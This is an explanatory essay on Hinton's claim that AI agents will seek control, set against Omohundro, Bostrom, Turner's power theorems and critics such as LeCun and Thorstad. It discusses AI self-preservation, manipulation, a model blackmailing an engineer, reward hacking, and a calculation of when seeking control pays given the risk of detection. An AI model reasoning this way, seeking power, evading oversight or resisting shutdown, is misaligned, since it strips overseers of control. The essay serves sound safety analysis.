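# Geoffrey Hinton's argument that AI with goals will seek more control

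## What Hinton said and how the argument runs

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, predicts that an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can choose its own intermediate steps will soon work out that more control helps with nearly anything it has to do. He argues that it will therefore try to get more control, and that people may lose control to it. Hinton presented the argument to a wide public in May 2023, through television and newspapers, and has repeated it, with changes, since then. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published much the same reasoning years earlier.

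He was 75 at the time, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and an engineering fellow at Google. He had helped to develop backpropagation, the method that neural networks (programs built from many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells) use to learn from their errors. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he was leaving Google. One reason was his age, and another, as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, was that he could not discuss AI safety freely while Google paid him, though DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he denied leaving in order to criticise the company. His warning was hard to dismiss because he had built much of the technology, had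 until recently thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years off, and gave up a senior post to say that he had changed his mind.

### Goals, subgoals and the airport

Hinton likes to explain the argument with the example of a journey. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the transcript of a New Yorker radio programme from November 2023, he tells the journalist Joshua Rothman, who had visited him in Canada, that Rothman will need to get to an airport to return to the United States. Being in the United States is the goal, the outcome Rothman is trying to reach. Getting to the airport is a subgoal, something he pursues only because it helps him reach another goal. An agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. An agent given the job of getting Rothman home would have to work out for itself that he needs to get to an airport, and then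 that he needs a taxi to get there.

Control means the ability to decide what happens, including by persuading people. Hinton often calls this "power". Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Hinton describes the alignment problem as the question of whether people can give AI systems goals that lead them to do useful things and never want to take over.

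A system can have a goal in this sense without having feelings. Hinton compares such a system to a chess computer, which is wired to try to win even though it has no ego that thinks about winning.

### How the wording changed during 2023

Hinton gave the earliest version of the argument on 2 May, the day after the news of his departure from Google, when the BBC asked him what he meant by "bad actors". He described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin decides to give robots the ability to create their own subgoals. According to the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he warned that this might eventually lead to subgoals like "I need to get more power".

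Hinton still mentioned bad actors in an interview that MIT Technology Review published the same day, but his argument no longer depended on them, since the subgoals worried him even if no bad actor seized the machines. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk* (Sotala, 2023) reproduces the passage. Hinton's example was energy, which he said almost always helps in biology, and he imagined robots rerouting all the electricity to their own chips. He called making more copies of oneself another "great subgoal". Control is more general than either, because whoever has it can also get electricity and make copies.

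Hinton made control his main example on 3 May, at EmTech Digital, a conference run by the same magazine. As Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton's "big worry" was that sooner or later someone would wire into AI systems the ability to create their own subgoals. He thought such a system would very quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", since it helps with other goals. He warned that "if these things get carried away with getting more control, we're in trouble." Brown adds that Hinton thought some versions of ChatGPT could already create subgoals. In a machine-made transcript of the talk, Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he says that they almost could, referring to set-ups in which ChatGPT calls on ChatGPT.

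By November, in Rothman's New Yorker profile of him, Hinton was arguing that people who want a system to be effective have to let it create its own subgoals, and that getting more control is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals" (Scanlan reprints the passage with the author's notes). He noted that control need not be physical, since Donald Trump could invade the Capitol "with words".

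This argument is much stronger than the one Hinton gave the BBC in May, which depended on someone first doing something reckless or wicked. In the November version, the danger comes with making a good product, which every company that sells AI wants to do. Hinton had also become more certain. He had earlier said that robots might eventually want power, but in the radio interview he said that AI "will certainly realize this very quickly".

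### Built-in goals and derived goals

At EmTech the interviewer, Will Douglas Heaven, raised the difficulty that the machines would need some motivation of their own. Hinton called this a very good point. He replied that evolution built goals into people that they find very hard to turn off. They eat, they avoid pain because it keeps them from damaging their bodies, and they have children. He gave the Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, as an example of a group that did turn one of these goals off, and said they are no longer around. AI systems did not evolve, so they have none of these built-in goals. Hinton allowed that all may be well if people can put the right goals in.

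Any wish for control would therefore have to come from somewhere else, and in Hinton's account the AI works it out from the goals it already has. "Whatever goals they do have were given to them by us," he told Rothman. This answers the objection that a machine with no ambition or fear has no reason to want power. The machine could seek power as a means to its goals, just as Rothman can go to an airport to catch a flight without being fond of airports.

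Hinton's argument is easier to challenge than a story about a power-hungry machine, because it treats control as a means to another goal. Unlike hunger, which comes whether or not eating is useful at the time, a derived goal lasts only as long as it serves the goal above it. A traveller going to the next town, for example, has no use for an airport. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often control helps an agent, and on how much control it needs before more stops being worth the effort.

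### The four claims

Hinton usually runs through the argument in three or four sentences, which makes it easy to accept or reject whole. It contains four separate claims:

1. The subgoal claim: effective agents must be able to set their own subgoals.
2. The usefulness claim: more control helps to achieve almost any goal.
3. The pursuit claim: capable agents will notice this and seek more control.
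4. The takeover claim: they may seek it so far that people lose control.

Hinton made the subgoal claim without hedging in The New Yorker and again in July 2025 at AI for Good, a summit held by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In Digital Watch's transcript of his session there, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he uses the airport example again, this time for a trip from Switzerland to North America. The claim is close to true by definition, since a program that needs somebody to write out every step is hardly an agent. It does not establish which subgoals an agent will choose, or whether its makers can rule some of them out.

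Hinton claims that more control is useful for "almost all goals", though in the radio interview he left out the "almost" and said it is "going to help with everything". At AI for Good he added a more important qualification, that more power would be helpful "other things being equal". Often they are not, because getting control takes effort and the attempt may provoke people to step in. Seeking control can therefore be useful in general but a poor choice for a particular task.

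In 2023 Hinton mostly says that AI will "realize" something about control, but an AI could realize that control would help without pursuing it. Most people know that they could do more with more money, and plenty of them do not chase it. In places Hinton does claim that AI will pursue control. In the radio interview, the AI systems conclude that the best thing is to "stop humans interfering" and get on with the job. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he said that AI, if it is smart, will "very quickly develop" the subgoal of getting more control, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. He gives no separate reason why AI would go from realizing that control is useful to pursuing it. He seems to think that an effective agent does what it knows to be useful.

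Hinton words the takeover claim most carefully. At EmTech he said the trouble comes "if these things get carried away", and nothing in the earlier steps explains why they would. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he said that if a digital superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it, according to the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture*. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* he calls the human position hopeless, but only "if they want control". These claims are about what would happen once an AI wanted control on a large scale, and they leave open how likely it is to want that. He is most uncertain in U of T News' *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, where he says that maybe people will be able to keep AI that is smarter than them benevolent, "But maybe not."

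Hinton is confident that an AI that did want control could get it through persuasion. He said at EmTech that systems that have read every novel and all of Machiavelli will be very good at manipulating people, and that people will not notice. Cutting such a system off from machinery would not help, because it could talk somebody into pulling the levers. He also expects people to let AI run the programs it writes, which gives it another way around the rules.

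At AI for Good, the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked Hinton about his public estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe for humanity within 20 years. Hinton more or less accepted the figure, agreed that it meant a 20% chance of losing everyone, and said that such numbers are "just gut feelings". The figure is worth little as a measurement, but it shows that Hinton does not think a takeover follows from the usefulness of control. He speaks of the first three claims as if they were nearly certain, so most of his doubt must be about the fourth, or about whether it all happens within 20 years.

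### Survival as a second subgoal

Later versions of the argument add survival as a second subgoal that nearly any agent would find useful. At Ai4, Hinton named two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and said there was "good reason to believe" that any agentic AI would try to stay alive. He had raised a similar idea in October 2023, when he told the television programme 60 Minutes that AI would learn to manipulate people so that they did not switch it off, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*.

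Hinton's reasoning about self-preservation is the same as for control, because a system that no longer exists cannot finish its task. At AI for Good he first said that language models would "get a self-preservation instinct", then corrected himself. "It's not an instinct," he said; the systems would have "figured out" that they need to survive. The correction is consistent with what he had said at EmTech about evolution. He made an exception for battle robots, whose builders would want to build in self-preservation from the start. He also pointed to a model that had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being turned off.

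The goals of survival and control support each other. People control the off switch, so an agent that needs to keep running has a reason to seek some control over it, even if its task requires no other power.

Hinton's more recent wording is broader. According to Egan in *Godfather of AI*, he told reporters in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had got out of their test environments and done real damage, that smarter systems would show "more and more complex intentions" and be more able to escape control. He based this forecast on events and did not mention subgoals in it.

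### Two worries that are easy to confuse with it

Hinton has other fears about AI, including misuse, and press reports tend to mix them together. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) lists election manipulation and war among his concerns, and reports his suggestion of a treaty modelled on the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention. In these cases the AI does what its owner wants, and the danger comes from the owner. Hinton told Rothman that bad actors and subgoals that an AI sets for itself are "very distinct" worries with "quite different solutions", although his own BBC example had mixed them. Governments want AI weapons to use against one another, but a takeover would be bad for all of them, and at EmTech Hinton took this as a reason to hope that they could cooperate.

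His other fear is that digital intelligence may be better than human intelligence. Ten thousand copies of one network can each study different data and then share what they learned by adjusting their connections in the same way, while a person who understands quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to the next person. "It is like aliens have landed on our planet," he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*. Superior intelligence would explain how an AI could win a struggle for control, and the argument about subgoals is meant to explain why it would start one.

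## Omohundro, Bostrom and why control is useful for most goals

Fifteen years before Hinton, Steve Omohundro explained why a machine might start such a struggle, and Nick Bostrom made the argument more carefully in 2012. Both spell out steps that Hinton skips, including why an AI that knows control is useful would act on that knowledge.

### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He posted the paper online in November 2007, and it appeared in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. By "drives" he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so nobody has to program them in. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, counts six drives in the paper: to improve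 oneself, be rational, preserve one's utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is), prevent counterfeit utility, protect oneself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) broadly defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Such a system has a strong reason to improve its own software, because one improvement benefits it for the rest of its existence. A careless change could alter its goals, so it first has to understand itself and spell out what those goals are. Omohundro doubts that engineers could prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code, since an intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve.

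Omohundro's argument that self-improving systems will become rational draws on economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Rivals can take money from anyone with such preferences. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent avoids these losses only if it behaves as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average desirability of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. Omohundro thought that a system able to inspect its own design would go further and remove every weakness it had the resources to fix.

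The other drives follow once the system maximises expected utility. A book-loving agent has reason to guard its utility function, because if somebody altered it to burn books, it would work against what it now values. A chess robot that measures success by an internal count of games won could raise the count and stop playing, which is the problem of counterfeit utility. The robot also has reason to avoid being switched off, since it could then play no chess, and to acquire computing power and money for chess books and tutors, since these would improve its play.

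Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if an engineer keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, it has reason to stop the engineer permanently, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder". It also has reason to rob banks. These results depend on chess being the only thing in the robot's utility function, which means that any gain in chess, however small, outweighs any harm to people. Omohundro proposed adding cooperative goals, backed by laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

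He also allowed for exceptions. For example, a system whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, called such goals "perverse" and thought them irrelevant to most real systems. He added that he had seen no evidence that creating goals aligned with human values was extremely hard, although simple proposals tended to bring back the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

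### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent values for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It answers the objection that a chess robot clever enough to outwit its engineers would also see that chess is not worth killing for. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of this skill and use it to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Bostrom notes some weak limits, such as that a very simple mind could not hold very complex motives. The thesis covers only what is possible and doesn't predict which goals AI systems will have.

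That would seem to make their behaviour unpredictable. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to recover some predictions. It holds that certain subgoals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The first half of this corresponds to Hinton's usefulness claim and the second half to his pursuit claim. Bostrom names five kinds of subgoal, and he limits each of them:

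- Self-preservation. An agent that is still around can keep working towards its goal, provided the goal reaches into the future. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.
- Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's final goals unchanged. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. It might nevertheless adopt a new one to make its promises believable to others.
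- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, but an agent with reliable expert advice may not need it. The sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock.
- Technological perfection. Better tools produce more from the same inputs, though the cost of developing and learning to use them can outweigh the gain.
- Resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any project. An agent without cheap ways to gather them, or one with equally strong rivals, may find that the effort does not pay.

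Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest task could keep finding uses for more resources. Suppose an AI's final goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to check the count, then check its checks, and so on indefinitely. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent still gains by continuing as long as checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do. The argument depends mostly on the first condition, because if each check had even a small downside, the agent would at some point do better to stop.

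Bostrom also objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns without any urge to, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want. Hinton made the same point in 2025 when he said that self-preservation in AI would not be an instinct.

### What Hinton keeps and what he leaves out

The three versions differ in the agent they assume, the subgoals they name and the strength of the conclusion.

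| | Omohundro | Bostrom | Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A powerful system of any design that improves itself until it is close to fully rational | An agent with enough intelligence to see what serves its final goal, above all a superintelligence | A trained neural network that can create its own subgoals |
| Subgoals | Six drives, from self-improvement to resources | Five categories, from self-preservation to resources | Control and survival; in one early interview also energy and copying |
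| Conclusion | Almost all such systems will have the drives unless designers counteract them | Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these subgoals | AI will very quickly see that control helps, and people may lose control |

Hinton's list is shorter, but control covers much of what he leaves out. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power in their papers, although resources, information and better reasoning are all ways of getting it. Goal preservation, which Bostrom considered in a sense more fundamental than survival, fits less easily under control. Its omission matters because developers correct a neural network by training it further, so an agent that protected its present goals would have a reason to resist correction even if nobody threatened to switch it off.

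Hinton also leaves out Omohundro's long passage about rationality. This makes his version easier to apply to existing technology, since it does not require a machine that rewrites its own code. But it also removes the explanation of why an agent that knows control is useful would seek it. In Omohundro's account, an agent that sees a net benefit in more control will seek it because it maximises expected utility, which means choosing whatever has the most expected benefit. A trained network does not necessarily choose its actions this way. Tarsney uses the same assumption about rational agents as a working model, but is sceptical of the argument that anything sufficiently optimised must come to fit it.

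Hinton called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" in the radio interview with The New Yorker. It is unclear whether he has ever credited Omohundro or Bostrom with the argument, or how much contact he had with either before 2023.

### Counting outcomes

All three authors rely on the claim that control is useful for most goals, and a small example shows why it is plausible. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to outcome A, while the second lets the agent choose between B, C and D. Somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goal might treat each of the four outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, in which case there is a three in four chance that the favourite is behind the second door.

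The agent does not have to value open options for their own sake. The 75% figure describes what an observer should expect before learning anything about the agent's goal. The agent knows its goal, and if its favourite is A, it will take the first door every time.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned this kind of counting into a theorem in 2021. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, they modelled the world as a finite set of states. The agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, and rewards that come later count for less. They defined the power of a state s as

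Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because power concerns only what the agent can still bring about. E is the average over all the reward functions considered possible. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent stays permanently in the outcome it picks. The position behind the first door then has a power of 0.5, and the position behind the second has a power of 0.75.

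The theorem also requires a symmetry between the options. Swapping the labels A and B turns the one outcome behind the first door into one of the three behind the second, so the second door contains a copy of the first. When this holds, and the agent cannot reach the outcomes behind either door any other way, the larger option is the best choice for "most" reward functions.

"Most" here refers to a count of the ways to assign rewards to outcomes. If the four outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. The top reward falls on A in six of these and behind the second door in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger option as favour the smaller. The count doesn't measure how often training would produce each rearrangement, and Thorstad bases an objection on this gap.

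The result is relevant to survival because models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. When they do, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that the best policies would tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents, but did not prove it.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires and found that they are biased towards some choices but not guaranteed to make them. The bias can be slight. If one door leads to three possible outcomes and another leads to four, the agent's favourite is behind the second door in four cases out of seven, or 57%. According to Clark, Gallow finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but none towards survival, which he gives no better than even odds. Tarsney sees a stronger case for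 survival, because a living agent can always do nothing and so get whatever would have happened without it. This argument works only if staying alive takes no effort or risk, and an agent that has to fight for control of its off switch faces both.

### When control has a price

No one has to give anything up to go through the second door, so the example favors the claim that control is useful. Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition and the thesis is no longer interesting. Hinton's qualification that more power helps "other things being equal" has the same weakness.

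Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task with the control it already has, and more control would raise this to 95%. To get more control, the agent has to do something that people may notice, and if they notice, they stop the agent and the task fails. With a 10% risk of being noticed, its overall chance of success is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, which is lower than the original 90%. With a 1% risk it is about 94%, so seeking more control improves its chances. The two choices are equal at a risk of about 5.3%.

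The agent's goal and the usefulness of control are the same in each case, and only the risk changes. An agent also has less reason to seek more control if it is already likely to reach its goal. If its chance of success without more control were only 50%, the attempt would be worth a risk of up to 47%. Whether seeking control makes sense for an agent therefore depends on how well people watch it and how likely it is to succeed with the control it has.

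A chance of failure behind the second door also undermines the counting argument. The agent can still reach A with certainty, but not B, C or D. The options behind the second door therefore no longer include a copy of the option behind the first, and the theorem does not apply.

Tarsney's analysis accounts for risk by comparing the probabilities that an agent can bring about, not just the outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every set of probabilities that the other offers, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power, but not certain to. If the extra power widens the agent's possibilities in every direction, as a large sum of money might, the agent will almost surely prefer it and will accept a small enough risk to get it.

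Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose chance decides which of the four outcomes in the earlier example happens, and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving a sixth for each of the others. Neither option is more powerful for every goal. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will choose the first, while an agent that cares about a single outcome will choose the second, which gives that outcome a probability of a half instead of a third.

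The prediction that an agent will seek power is much firmer when the agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent that maximises expected utility, no position is better than absolute power, and a position close to it is nearly as good. Such an agent has reason to seek power unless it can already expect a very good result without it, or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large. If many agents compete and even the strongest cannot hope to come close to absolute power, knowing that power is useful may be little help in predicting what any of them will do.

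Hinton's takeover claim concerns an AI that is far more capable than people and can talk them into almost anything. Tarsney's result supports his claim about such a system. It gives much less support to the idea that an ordinary AI agent, with a limited task and people watching it, will very quickly seek control.

Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random. Developers train AI for particular purposes, and it could have values that make it averse to seeking power. One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each give way if anyone asked for something else, so each of them has absolute power over the order. An AI would have to take control away from people only if they would otherwise prevent what it was aiming for.

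## Does it follow that AI will seek control?

An agent can know that control would help it and still not seek control, and most of Hinton's critics object to his argument on this point. Yoshua Bengio disputes an earlier step, the claim that an effective system must set its own subgoals. He thinks people could get much of what they want from AI that is not an agent.

### An AI without goals of its own

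Bengio shares Hinton's fear that people will lose control of AI. In February 2025 he and several colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without acting in it. One part of the system would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. Someone could ask it how likely a drug is to work, and it would answer without trying to influence whether anyone took the drug. More control would be of no use to it because it would not be trying to achieve anything in the world.

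The Scientist AI proposal accepts Hinton's reasoning about agents and tries to avoid building them. If Hinton is right that an effective system needs to create its own subgoals, a system that doesn't would be less effective. Customers want software that books the flight, and a forecast of whether the booking would go through is much less useful to them. Scientist AI might also be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carry out each answer.

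Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guard. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Companies could then keep their agents, so Hinton's point about effectiveness would be much weaker. But the guard would have to understand the plans of agents that may be cleverer than it is.

### LeCun on testosterone and on design

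Yann LeCun rejects the claim that AI will seek control. In Rothman's profile of Hinton, which Scanlan reprints, he says that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence and that "it has to do with testosterone". This is a good objection to the view that intelligence brings ambition, but Hinton does not hold that view. He expects AI to seek control as a means to other goals, as a traveller heads for an airport to get somewhere else. Rothman replies to LeCun that ant colonies do not "want" anything but still find food, cross rivers and kill competitors in vast numbers. The ants show that a system can expand at others' expense without any wish to dominate, although their behaviour evolved and they did not work it out as a means to something else.

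In October 2019, LeCun had argued over the same question in Facebook comments with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables that person, its best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving would end once it had delivered the coffee. He added that engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or without a way to add more when it misbehaved.

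That reply is about engineering rather than testosterone, and so is LeCun's other remark in the profile, that it will be "relatively easy" to design AI systems whose objectives align with people's. This is a real objection to Hinton's argument, because a subgoal depends on the goal it is derived from. If the coffee robot's objective also heavily penalizes harming or overruling people, pressing the button is no longer the best plan, and a cleverer robot will be better at finding a plan that avoids it.

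According to Digital Watch, Nicholas Thompson put a related view of LeCun's to Hinton at AI for Good, that AI would turn against people only if they designed bad intentions into it. Hinton answered that ordinary goals could lead an agent to seek power. He may be right about that without refuting LeCun. Someone would still have to design a safeguard against this, and the two men disagree about how hard that is.

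LeCun calls his own plan "objective-driven AI". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quotes him as wanting to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only towards objectives people give them, within guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, these guardrails include two broad ones, subservience to humans and empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over or swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

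Engineers can write the rule about the knife because they can say in advance what would break it. A rule against taking control from people is much harder to write, because control includes persuasion, and an assistant that gives good advice is constantly changing what people do.

The online essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes a fuller version of the design. In that version, the agent acts to keep an "intrinsic cost" low over the long run, and engineers can hard-wire basic drives into the part that computes the cost. LeCun suggests a drive to feel good when people nearby are joyful, which is meant to produce empathy, but also drives to influence the state of the world and to have a full supply of energy. For Hinton, control and energy are only means to other goals, whereas this agent would pursue something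 close to both for their own sake. Its behavior would depend on the balance between the drives, so LeCun needs a reliable way to set that balance before he can call the problem easy. His confidence is also less justified for today's language models, whose goals come from training rather than from a part that engineers write by hand.

### Thorstad and the bank robbery

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the same step without relying on any particular design. He thinks that writers on instrumental convergence run together claims of very different strength, and Thorstad separates three of them:

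- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

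Bostrom's thesis has two parts, Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, but Hinton's takeover claim needs something like Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying", and Thorstad denies that the first implies the second. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples now and then, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

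The robber in this example runs no risk of being caught, so Thorstad's objection is different from the point that seeking control may not be worth the danger of discovery. Even if an AI could easily escape notice, its other values could still hold it back.

Thorstad allows that AI systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. An agent would have to be much more misaligned to seek catastrophic power. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls "catastrophic underweighting". Or it might care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm, which he calls "rapid swamping". For example, an agent might count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points and each cancer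 patient it cures as a gain of one. If taking control would let it cure ten million more patients, it would come out nine million points ahead, so it would take control even though it counts disempowerment as a harm.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the counting theorem of Turner and colleagues. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that one can describe a version of him with the opposite preference does not mean he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her increases the number of bad versions one can describe, but makes none of them more likely. For the same reason, he argues, counting possible values is a poor way to learn which values training will produce. He also imagines replacing an AI's shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where it could do nothing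 but count sheep in different ways. The theorem would then predict that most agents go there and stay. If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to fix, and if it is wrong, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

### Whether the other values can be relied on

The bank example works because Thorstad has scruples, which he got from growing up among other people, while Omohundro's chess robot has none. Values can restrain an AI only if its makers have managed to instill them and they hold in situations that training did not cover.

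Thorstad sets out several reasons to doubt this. Developers often reward something that is only close to what they want. One agent was supposed to keep the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block, so it learned to turn the block on its side and let it fall. Even when the reward is right, the system may learn a different goal that happened to coincide with it in training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A system with bad goals might also have reason to hide them.

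He replies that these were very simple systems. Language models learn from text covering nearly all areas of human knowledge, and they understand what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up the research, an idea from a scenario of Russell's. The model refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without creating needless harm.

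The refusal is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the request, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do halfway through a long task, with real tools and an obstacle in its way. GPT-4o gave up nothing by refusing. Hinton has described how a model might understand something and still behave badly. In an August 2026 interview with Newsthink, which Red Sky Alliance's *That’s Very Scary* quotes, he imagined training a chatbot to give wrong answers on purpose. The chatbot would know "perfectly well" that the answers were wrong, but it might learn that lying is acceptable. More knowledge would not correct this, because the chatbot would not be mistaken about the facts.

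Thorstad also argues against a somewhat stronger claim than Hinton needs. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents, but a single sufficiently capable one could be enough for a takeover. Even if nearly every system had scruples, people would still depend on how the few without them behaved. Thorstad could fairly answer that someone still has to show that even one such agent is likely. He concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the danger, and does not try to prove that AI will be safe. He is right about this in Hinton's case, because Hinton gives no argument that an AI's other values will fail to restrain it.

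### Reducing carbon dioxide

Hinton has moved partway toward Thorstad's position. In the Newsthink interview, he imagined someone giving a chatbot the goal of reducing the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said the chatbot, "being fairly smart," works out that the best way is to get rid of people. This is Omohundro's chess robot with a different goal, unless the chatbot has not understood why anyone would want less carbon dioxide.

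Hinton told the story differently in a September interview with The Atlantic, which Ma (2026) describes in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In this version, a moderately intelligent agent decides to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would see that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in, and that removing them was probably not what they intended.

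Hinton concedes here that a badly worded request no longer leads to disaster by itself, and that greater intelligence makes this particular disaster less likely. But he still claims that AI will seek control. He said that AI systems' main concern at present is achieving whatever goal people give them, not people's well-being. In his view, even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task made that essential, and it would often take control away from them "because that's the way to get stuff done".

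An AI clever enough to see that people do not want to die should also be able to see that they do not want to lose control. But while killing everyone would defeat the purpose of the request, since nobody would be left to enjoy the better climate, taking control might serve it. An AI could close coal plants over the objections of voters and owners, and judge correctly that it had given people the cleaner air they asked for. Ruling this out would require an AI that cares about people's say in the decision as well as their welfare.

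The outcome in the September version is also milder than the extinction that Hinton's 20% figure refers to, since people might lose the power to decide and still live comfortably. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, distinguishes several senses in which AI might disempower people and argues that many could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

### An AI that cares like a mother

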